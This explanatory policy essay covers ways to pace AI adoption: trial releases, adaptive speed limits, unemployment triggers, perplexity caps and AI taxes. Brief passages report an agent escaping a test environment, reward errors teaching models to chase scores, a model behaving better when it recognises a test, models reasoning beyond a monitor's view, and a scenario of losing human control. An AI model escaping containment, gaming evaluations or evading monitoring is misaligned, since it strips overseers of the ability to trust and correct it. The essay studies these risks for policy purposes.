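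Even when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning doesn't always call for caution. It makes society adopt less AI than it otherwise would between 15% and 25%, but between 25% and 29% it makes society adopt some when it would otherwise have adopted none.

The argument is strongest for harms that appear quickly and only at scale. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, which work the same way inside and outside the test. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by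 giving them personal tuition. A test that detected only the first effect would delay a useful technology.

But the model also assumes that one period of full adoption reveals everything. If a harm takes ten years to appear, adopting quickly exposes everyone without revealing the harm any sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits better in such cases, including that of the pupils who slowly lose the ability to write.

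In both models, therefore, much depends on whether society could go back. One reason it might not be able to is that workers may lack the skills to do without AI. In *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai 2026), workers build expertise through practice, and using AI raises their output today but can slow that learning. The economy can settle into a state in which one group of workers has low skills and depends on AI completely. Withdrawing AI from them would be costly even if it had turned out to be harmful. A hospital that keeps its staff practised in working without AI preserves its ability to reverse course. In Gans's example, making adoption reversible raises the tolerable chance of harm from 15% to 39% without requiring anyone to slow down.

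### Testing on a few people first

Learning by doing does not have to involve everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study trials in which a developer releases a system to a limited number of users and then decides whether to release it to the rest. The chance that a trial produces useful information is

$$\left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{a}$$

where $n$ is the number of users in the trial, $\kappa$ is the number that would make the information certain, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. If certainty requires the whole population and $a$ is one half, a trial on 4% of people has a 20% chance of being informative. In Gans's model, adoption by 4% would reveal a harm only 4% of the time. As $a$ approaches zero, even a tiny trial is enough. Much of the case for rapid adoption thus depends on small trials being uninformative.

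Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The best trial size depends on the later value of the information and the expected harm to society now from each extra user. When $a$ is one half, doubling that expected harm reduces the best trial to a quarter of its size.

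The argument for limiting the number of users rather than taxing harm is that developers and regulators may honestly disagree about the risk. Suppose the regulator expects a system to do $100 million of harm, while the developer expects $10 million. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it will plan for a bill of $10 million and release the system too widely. The regulator could charge in advance instead, but the correct charge depends partly on what the developer believes, and developers would exaggerate their worries to reduce it. A limit on users avoids this problem because an overoptimistic developer will sell only up to the limit. It also works when the developer could not afford to pay for the harm.

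Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026 as a real example of a limited release. Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to the Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before wider deployment. In Guerreiro and colleagues' theoretical model, unregulated developers also run trials when they think the risk is high enough, but they run too few and include too many people because they ignore most of the harm to others.

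Firms that buy AI have their own reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that pilots make sense when they build abilities the firm can still use after the next model arrives. Such pilots help the firm avoid an expensive mistake, but give it little reason to look for harm to others.

Trials have two limits. The first is that some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. A trial in 1% of firms could show whether AI replaces their clerks, but not what happens to clerks' wages when every firm uses AI. The second is irreversibility, which Guerreiro and colleagues treat too simply. Their model represents it by giving the second period no weight, so testing has no value and the regulator either allows full release or forbids it. In practice, even if the people in a trial could never go back, their experience would inform the decision about everybody else.

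### A cap that rises with the evidence

A trial followed by a decision is a limit with two steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to many steps. In its model, a developer decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and the scale can never go down. Evidence comes from larger scale and from the passage of time. Some of it may require both, as when a side effect of heavy use appears only after several years.

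Their adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date, and the developer can choose any scale up to that cap without paying anything. The regulator calculates the cap by working out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself, given only what she knows now, and she updates the answer as she learns. The cap never falls, but it rises faster after good news and can stay where it is after bad news.

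The regulator does not know what the developer has privately learned or how little it cares about harm to others. For any rule she might choose, some combination of these two unknowns would produce the worst result for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the worst result under the adaptive speed limit is at least as good as the worst result under any other rule.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by controlling the technology herself, because the developer might know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit matches that result if the developer always goes as fast as the cap allows. The last step is to show that society does not lose when the developer goes slower.

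As a simple example that ignores the value of waiting for more news, suppose scaling up a technology would bring society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous. Society should go ahead only if the chance of safety is above one half. The developer receives the whole gain but would bear only 2 of the loss, so it wants to go ahead whenever the chance is above one sixth. If it holds back voluntarily, it must have seen evidence that puts the chance below one sixth, which is also too low for society to go ahead.

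Other rules can offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. Such a rule must have the same cap and must not penalise a developer for reaching it, so it can differ only in the payments or charges below the cap, such as a reward for approaching it. Once the developer is below the cap, the regulator would do better to remove that reward, so that a worried developer can stop early. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among rules with the guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would not later want to change in this way, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. This makes the rule credible only in a narrow sense, because it doesn't protect a regulator from lobbying or a change of government.

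Several assumptions carry the result:

- **The scale can't be reduced.** If it could, going too fast would be a smaller mistake, and Gans's case for learning through rapid use would become stronger.
- **The regulator can see the scale.** A cap on AI use needs a measure of use that firms cannot easily disguise.
- **No rival operates outside the rule.** The model has a single developer. With competing firms, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that joint restraint cannot last if the risk is too low.
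- **The developer is never more cautious than society.** A firm may hold back from a useful experiment because the lessons would mostly benefit later adopters, and a cap does nothing to correct that.

### From evidence to a rate

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should sit and who should decide. A rough figure can come from comparing how fast use grows with how long a harm takes to show. If a harm takes $D$ years to become visible and the regulator will not let use grow more than $F$-fold in that time, use can multiply by at most $F^{1/D}$ each year. None of the models contains this rule, but it shows how much the answer varies. If use may at most double before the harm becomes visible:

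| Time for the harm to show | Fastest growth in use |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold a year |
| 1 year | 2-fold a year |
| 3 years | 26% a year |
| 10 years | 7% a year |

A single rate for all AI would therefore make little sense. A regulator could let a tool for detecting card fraud spread quickly if its mistakes appeared within weeks, but slow the spread of an AI tutor for young children if its effects might take a decade to measure. The delay would reveal those effects only if somebody followed the children who used the tutor and compared them with children who didn't. For harms that depend on the number of uses, such as the chatbot's rare bad advice, a large and closely watched trial would work better than slow growth.

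An obvious weakness of the rule is that it covers only harms that people have thought to look for. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge with hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The lack of significant harm is useful evidence about harms that appear quickly, but much weaker evidence about slow ones, because few people had used the more powerful systems for more than three years.

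Slowing down can also give people time to repair a harm they already know about. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adaptive speed limit keeps its properties if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as long as repair is no easier at larger scale. The right speed then depends on how quickly repairs succeed.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this calculation for frontier AI development, where the harm is an irreversible loss of human control. He considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at close to 1% and delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. In his scenario, the risk from the final model without further safety research would be about 57 times the cap. Research would have to halve that risk almost six times, and each halving would take about three months even if the developer devoted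 all its computing power to safety. The total is just over 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both limits. He bases the assumed productivity on the judgments of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

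## Measuring how fast AI is changing the economy

The ceilings developed so far limit either the number of workers displaced per year or the annual growth in AI use. A regulator who adopts either one needs data that show the economy is nearing the ceiling while there is still time to act. No existing data series does this well. Data on AI use are available within weeks but reveal little about jobs, while data on jobs arrive later and don't show whether AI caused the changes.

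### How much AI is in use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating portion of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have recently used AI. By the end of 2025, about 18% had. The results come out within weeks, which is fast for an official statistic. But in late 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. The reported share jumped from about 10% to about 17%, so the change of wording would have breached a cap on growth in reported use.

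Other surveys report very different levels of AI use. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*, the preliminary findings of a task force that two US senators co-chair, cites a 2025 global survey in which 88% of organisations reported using AI. Much of the gap comes from who answers, since most American businesses are tiny and international surveys of this kind tend to reach large organisations. Neither figure shows how deeply firms use AI. A bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. Once nearly every firm reports using AI, the figure can barely rise, however much more work AI takes over.

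AI companies can directly observe how their products are used. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory matched conversations with the company's Claude models to lists of occupational tasks. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use covered 33%, or about 35% of that potential. Such data can be just weeks old when it appears, but the company decides when to publish. The data also omits rivals' products, and a task that appears in it may still take up most of an employee's day.

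The 94% is an exposure score. To build one, analysts break each occupation into tasks and judge whether a language model could do each task much faster without loss of quality. Estimates vary widely, and SCSP cites a range of 20% to 50% for the share of current work tasks that existing or near-term AI could automate. Exposure scores show where displacement might happen, but they can't track how fast the economy is changing, because they measure what AI could do and change only when someone rescores the tasks.

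### Activity and results

Even a perfect measure of AI use would not show how much the economy had changed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several stages of software production and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

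If both figures applied to the same firm, it would be producing 2.8 times as much code activity and 1.3 times as many releases, so each release would involve more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra work probably accumulates at later stages, such as human review. An index based on activity would show 180% growth, six times the 30% shown by one based on releases, and a regulator could defend either. The later stages are the better guide for protecting jobs, since speeding up one step of people's work doesn't allow an employer to do without them.

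Productivity, meaning output per hour worked, is the last stage. SCSP finds signs that American productivity is rising after a long wait, but it classes both productivity and employment as lagging indicators, which miss changes in the content of work as they happen. The official figures come out quarterly, more than a month after the quarter ends, and are later revised. They are also too coarse to show a small effect clearly. If AI raised productivity by a total of 1.4% over four years, the lowest estimate Levy Yeyati uses for the total gain, it would add about 0.35 percentage points a year to a growth rate that often moves by more than a point for other reasons.

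Another problem with basing a limit on productivity is that productivity rises whether AI replaces workers or makes them better at their jobs, so the limit would restrain both.

### Jobs lost because of AI

The most direct measure is a count of layoffs that employers blame on AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts in the United States, counted about 55,000 such cuts in 2025, under 5% of all those it recorded. That is about 0.03% of the workforce, or roughly one eightieth of the retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati uses as a reference. Some single announcements in 2026 have been much larger, including one in May when, according to Brookings, Meta laid off 8,000 people and cited a pivot to AI.

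Unlike every other job measure, announcements often come before the job losses. But employers have motives for choosing one explanation over another. Brookings notes that some observers see the technology companies' statements as "AI washing", a way to cover up earlier over-hiring and impress investors. The count also misses employers who say nothing and those who stop recruiting. If ten clerks retire from a firm and it advertises only two posts, eight jobs have gone without a layoff or even a withdrawn advertisement.

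Employment data for exposed occupations reflect those missing jobs and don't depend on anyone's account of the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 19% gap for young workers is one such measure. Payroll records can supply the data within a month or two, although a trend takes several more months to become clear. Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in many ways, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Software firms, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and later faced higher interest rates. SCSP reports that entry-level roles in exposed occupations have contracted over several years, but says that AI's part in this "remains debated".

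Call centres should be an easy place to measure AI's economic effects, because chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than ten years of growth. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

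It also began in rich countries, which fits two explanations. Firms there may have been the first to buy chatbots, or they may have kept moving call-centre work abroad, as they had for decades. Job growth in the Philippines offers some support for the second explanation. Contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). But that figure covers more than call centres, and both explanations could be true. Offshoring alone would not easily explain a fall in the worldwide total, though self-service apps could.

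To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know which call centres had installed chatbots and when, how many calls each centre received, and how staffing changed at similar centres without chatbots. Employers hold most of that information. The decline is also slow, about 2% a year. Call centres lose far more staff than that through ordinary turnover, so employers could have caused the decline without announcing any layoffs.

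People who lose call-centre jobs do not always end up out of work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. A count of displaced workers would include these people, but unemployment figures would leave most of them out.

### A worked trigger

Suppose a law tightens a pace limit whenever unemployment has risen by more than a set amount over the past twelve months. American unemployment figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, so they contain sampling error. In the technical note to its *Employment Situation* release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the 90% confidence interval for a monthly change in the number of unemployed people as about plus or minus 300,000. Such an interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so

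$$\text{standard error} = \frac{300{,}000}{1.645} \approx 182{,}000$$

If the legal trigger is a rise of 300,000 in measured unemployment and true unemployment has not changed, sampling error alone will set it off in 5% of months. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a trigger of about 480,000.

The trigger also has to fire when it should. If the true rise exactly equals the threshold, the trigger has a 50% chance of firing. For a 90% chance, the true rise must exceed the threshold by 1.28 standard errors. This requires a true rise of about 534,000 for the looser trigger and 714,000 for the stricter one.

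Those figures count people who are out of work at one time. The number displaced over a year is larger, since some of them will already have found jobs. With Levy Yeyati's rate of return to work when there is no queue, 1.26 per year, extra displacement of $D$ workers a year raises unemployment after $t$ years by

$$U(t) = \frac{D}{1.26}\left(1-e^{-1.26\,t}\right)$$

For a workforce of 170 million, this gives the following delays before a single month's figure has a 90% chance of setting off the trigger:

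| Extra displacement, % of workforce per year | Looser trigger (46% false alarms a year) | Stricter trigger (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never (84% at best) | Never (51% at best) |
| 0.75 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 1.0 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2.6 | 2 months | 2 months |

A sudden jump in displacement to 2.6% a year, the reference retraining capacity, would therefore show up quickly, but a rate of 0.5% a year, or 850,000 people, might never set off the stricter trigger.

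Real delays would be longer. Publication takes a few weeks, and the error in a twelve-month change is larger than in a one-month change because the survey reinterviews fewer of the same households. People who give up looking for work drop out of the unemployment count, although they are among those the limit is supposed to protect. A twelve-month comparison would also stop detecting steady displacement. If displacement stayed at 1% a year, unemployment would settle at a higher level, and by the end of the second year the annual rise would have fallen to about 270,000. Both triggers would have stopped firing while people were losing their jobs as fast as before. A fixed starting month would avoid this, but an unusual reading in that month would distort every later comparison.

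Recessions are a bigger problem. In 2008 and 2009, the number of unemployed people rose by several million within a year for reasons unrelated to AI, which would have set off either trigger.

One remedy is to compare occupations exposed to AI with the rest. Suppose a fifth of unemployed people last worked in exposed jobs. The regulator takes the rise in unemployment in that group and subtracts a quarter of the rise among the other unemployed, which cancels any shock that hits both groups in proportion to their size. Sampling variance is roughly proportional to group size, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2+0.25^2\times 0.8}=0.5$ times the original, or about 91,000. The looser trigger could then detect a rise of about 267,000, half as large as before, if all the displacement was in exposed jobs. But recessions rarely hit occupations in proportion. The survey also classifies unemployed people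 by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to neither group.

### Gaming the index

Once a limit depends on a figure, the people it restricts have a reason to change the figure. A firm facing a limit on layoffs can let staff leave without replacing them, end contracts with outside suppliers or make the cuts abroad. If the limit covers only certain occupations, the firm can give the same people new job titles. Firms that now exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to please investors would start to play it down. The Census Bureau's survey has worked partly because a business loses nothing by saying that it uses AI.

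The household survey is much harder to manipulate, because no single employer can change the result and respondents gain nothing by misreporting. It is also the noisiest and least specific of the measures. A regulator could use it to decide when to act, and use company data only to work out which firms or uses of AI were responsible. Statisticians independent of the regulator would need to set the list of exposed occupations in advance, since either side could otherwise change the result by adding or removing a few large occupations.

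### Disclosure bills

Some legislators want employers to report AI's effects on jobs directly. The leading federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Reports would cover workers laid off or hired because of AI, workers retrained, and vacated positions that the employer chose not to fill.

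The last item would capture some of the job losses that layoff counts miss, such as the eight clerks' jobs that nobody advertised. It would still miss jobs that a growing company would have created without AI. A quarterly report would also arrive too late to detect a sudden jump in its first weeks, though it could explain the jump afterwards.

The hardest part is determining whether AI caused a job loss. Under the bill, employers themselves report whether a loss was substantially due to AI. New York has tried a simpler version since 2025, when it added a question about automation to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. In roughly the first year, reporters who checked the notices found no employer that had answered yes, though companies elsewhere were telling investors that AI was letting them cut staff. Audits could help, for example by comparing a company's reports with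 its software purchases and its statements to shareholders.

Hawley and Warner's bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Warner also co-chairs the SCSP task force, which has concluded that data on AI's effects do not yet exist at the scale or quality needed to track them in real time.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

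A limit on capability needs a different measure, and in November and December 2026 the two leading American developers disagreed publicly about what it should be. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

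$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and lower is better. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks well.

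Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's latest unreleased model is at 0.732, so at the recent rate the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months.

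On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed common limits based on the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, quoted in Downes (2026), which has the same title, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

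Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and say that OpenAI itself lost ground to competitors when it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. But they did not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes, a Canadian education technologist, dismissed their post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

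The measure has advantages. It sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as most tests do, and developers can take it before reinforcement learning begins. It can also warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures, released Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the dispute by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. They show loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the loss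 figures are comparable only within a company.

| Developer | Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

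A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they adjust the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

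The third objection is that capping only pretraining could make models less safe, because developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan offered some evidence that stronger pretraining helps. In automated audits of four models that went through later training together, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, where lower is better. He called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would elsewhere.

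A serious counterargument is that better-pretrained models are harder to monitor because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks models can do this way grows as loss falls. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well, though nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough.

A cap on loss could slow progress even if reinforcement learning were unrestricted. Ivanov estimated the cap's effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose developers publish the trained weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a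 cap had pushed all of those companies' effort into other methods.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so the same score could mean different things at different companies. A neutral body could test models on a secret text and score them per character instead of per token, but it would need access to models that companies keep for internal use.

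Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring to get at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

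Computing power, the measure used in several existing laws, looks weaker than any of these. California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time.

Perplexity is a very indirect measure of how fast AI is changing the economy. The perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. During that time, reinforcement learning turned chatbots into systems that could carry out long tasks, and businesses began using them for ordinary work. A limit set in 2023 that let perplexity fall only slightly below GPT-4's would have permitted nearly all of this change.

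## Slowing adoption with taxes

An employer has a financial reason to replace a worker with AI once AI can do the job more cheaply. A tax on AI delays that point by raising AI's cost. The faster AI is getting cheaper, the shorter the delay, and when prices fall quickly, a modest tax delays it by only weeks.

### How much time a tax buys

Suppose a clerk costs her employer $5,000 a month, an AI system that could do all her work costs $10,000 a month, and the system's price halves every year. The halving rate is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not a forecast. Without a tax, the system costs the same as the clerk after 12 months. A 10% tax raises today's price to $11,000, which takes about 13.7 months to fall to $5,000, so the tax delays that point by about seven weeks.

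If the price falls by a fraction $d$ each year and the tax rate is $\tau$, then

$$\text{delay in months} = \frac{12\,\ln(1+\tau)}{-\ln(1-d)}$$

The gap between the two dates doesn't depend on the clerk's wage or the starting price. Adding a fixed cost for someone to check the system's work would move both dates by the same amount.

| Tax rate | Delay if AI's price falls 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
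|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | 0.2 months |
| 10% | 10.9 months | 1.7 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 46 months | 7 months | 2.1 months |
| 100% | 79 months | 12 months | 3.6 months |

These delays would occur only if AI companies passed the whole tax on to their customers and if price were what held employers back, which it often isn't. If the first model able to do the clerk's job costs $250 a month, a 10% tax adds $25 and delays nothing. The tax would have to exceed 1,900% to make the model more expensive than the clerk.

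A constant percentage tax delays the automation of every job by the same interval. Automation pauses when the tax begins and then resumes at its old pace, so as many people lose their jobs in the worst year as would have without the tax. The tax rate has to keep rising to slow that pace. If the price of AI halves every year and the government wants the price after tax to halve only every two years, it needs a tax of 41% after one year, 100% after two and 466% after five.

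Temporary taxes of 5% to 7% in Beraja and Zorzi's simulation added six years to the time automation took to reach its halfway point, but the automation they modeled spread over decades. If AI's price halves every year, a 6% tax delays adoption by one month.

### What to tax

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, covers everything from water fees for data centres to a wealth tax. The candidates that bear most directly on the pace of adoption differ in who pays and in whether the tax keeps its force as AI improves:

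| What is taxed | Who pays | Tax per job as AI gets cheaper | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and software, as a percentage of price | Employers | Shrinks | No agreed definition |
| Tokens, at a fixed charge each | AI providers | Stays the same if token use does | Providers can redefine the token |
| AI revenue, as a percentage | AI providers | Shrinks | AI bundled into other products |
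| Computing power, at a fixed charge per calculation | AI providers or data centres | Shrinks as models become more efficient | Also hits uses that threaten no jobs |
| Job cuts, for example by the payroll tax saved | Employers | Stays the same | Proving that AI was the cause |

It is hard to define what these taxes should apply to. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's September 2026 bill puts a price on "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data, as Leahey (2026) pointed out. A one-line question can lead to an hour of computation, while a large file may need very little.

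A fixed charge per token has a big advantage over a percentage tax because it automatically rises relative to the price as prices fall. If prices halve every year, a charge equal to 10% of today's price will equal 320% of the price in five years. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge of this kind. But it works only if the token is a stable unit, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that a provider can redefine it. The paper favors a tax on revenue, which is harder to disguise. A revenue tax, though, is a percentage tax, so it would produce the short delays shown above.

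A tax on the computing power used to train models affects their capabilities more than their adoption. Even so, the economist Simon Johnson thinks governments should consider one as a way to slow automation.

### Collecting a token tax

*Position*, by the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), sets out the most detailed plan for a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that bills $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer is, wherever the model runs. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt. Rates would vary by model family and language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

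AI companies could under-report their tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would act as auditor, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model. The developer can still cheat by splitting the same text into tokens differently, by secretly substituting a cheaper model, or by leaving out the hidden tokens that a model uses for reasoning.
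2. If that check fails, the developer pays according to the average token use for that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil.
3. If the average can't settle the bill either, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable, but they call the first two stages unsolved problems. For now, auditing would depend on the third stage, which they want to keep as a last resort because developers would object to revealing their intellectual property. Some cloud companies also develop AI models, so they would be auditing themselves. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has no cloud company to monitor it, so the researchers suggest an international register of advanced chips for such cases.

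Some of this effort may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax inspector can check the invoices, as with any sales tax. Token counts matter mainly when a company sells AI as part of something else, such as an accounting package.

Setting the token tax as a percentage surcharge also weakens one of their arguments against taxing computation. They argue that if a developer halves the computation needed for 1,000 tokens, a compute tax would halve while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage surcharge would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers.

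A more basic problem with using the plan to limit the pace of change is that it taxes only final consumption and exempts AI that one business sells to another. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would pay the tax, but an insurer that used AI to replace its claims staff would not. Irwin and colleagues follow the proposal by Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *The future of tax policy* to tax final AI services and spare productive investment. This is a sensible way to raise money without holding back growth, but it leaves out most of the AI use that displaces workers.

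### Proposals from legislators and AI companies

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in Congress on 6 August. It would also tax business use. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5%, and the money would fund public jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

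According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the bill uses U-4, a broad measure of unemployment. U-4 also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none, but the tax would still rise in any recession.

Casar wants the tax to slow AI adoption. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he called slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because delaying layoffs gives workers time to adapt. But the bill is mainly a way to pay for jobs, since a 3% tax would delay layoffs by only about two weeks if AI's price halves every year.

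Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that any tax on AI that sharply reduces its use also shrinks the tax base, and that any that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

Other bills in Congress are even less direct. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes plans by Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner to end a tax break for data-centre equipment, and a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas to charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects her bill to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. This would change who owns the companies but have little direct effect on the price of using AI. Congress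 has passed none of these proposals.

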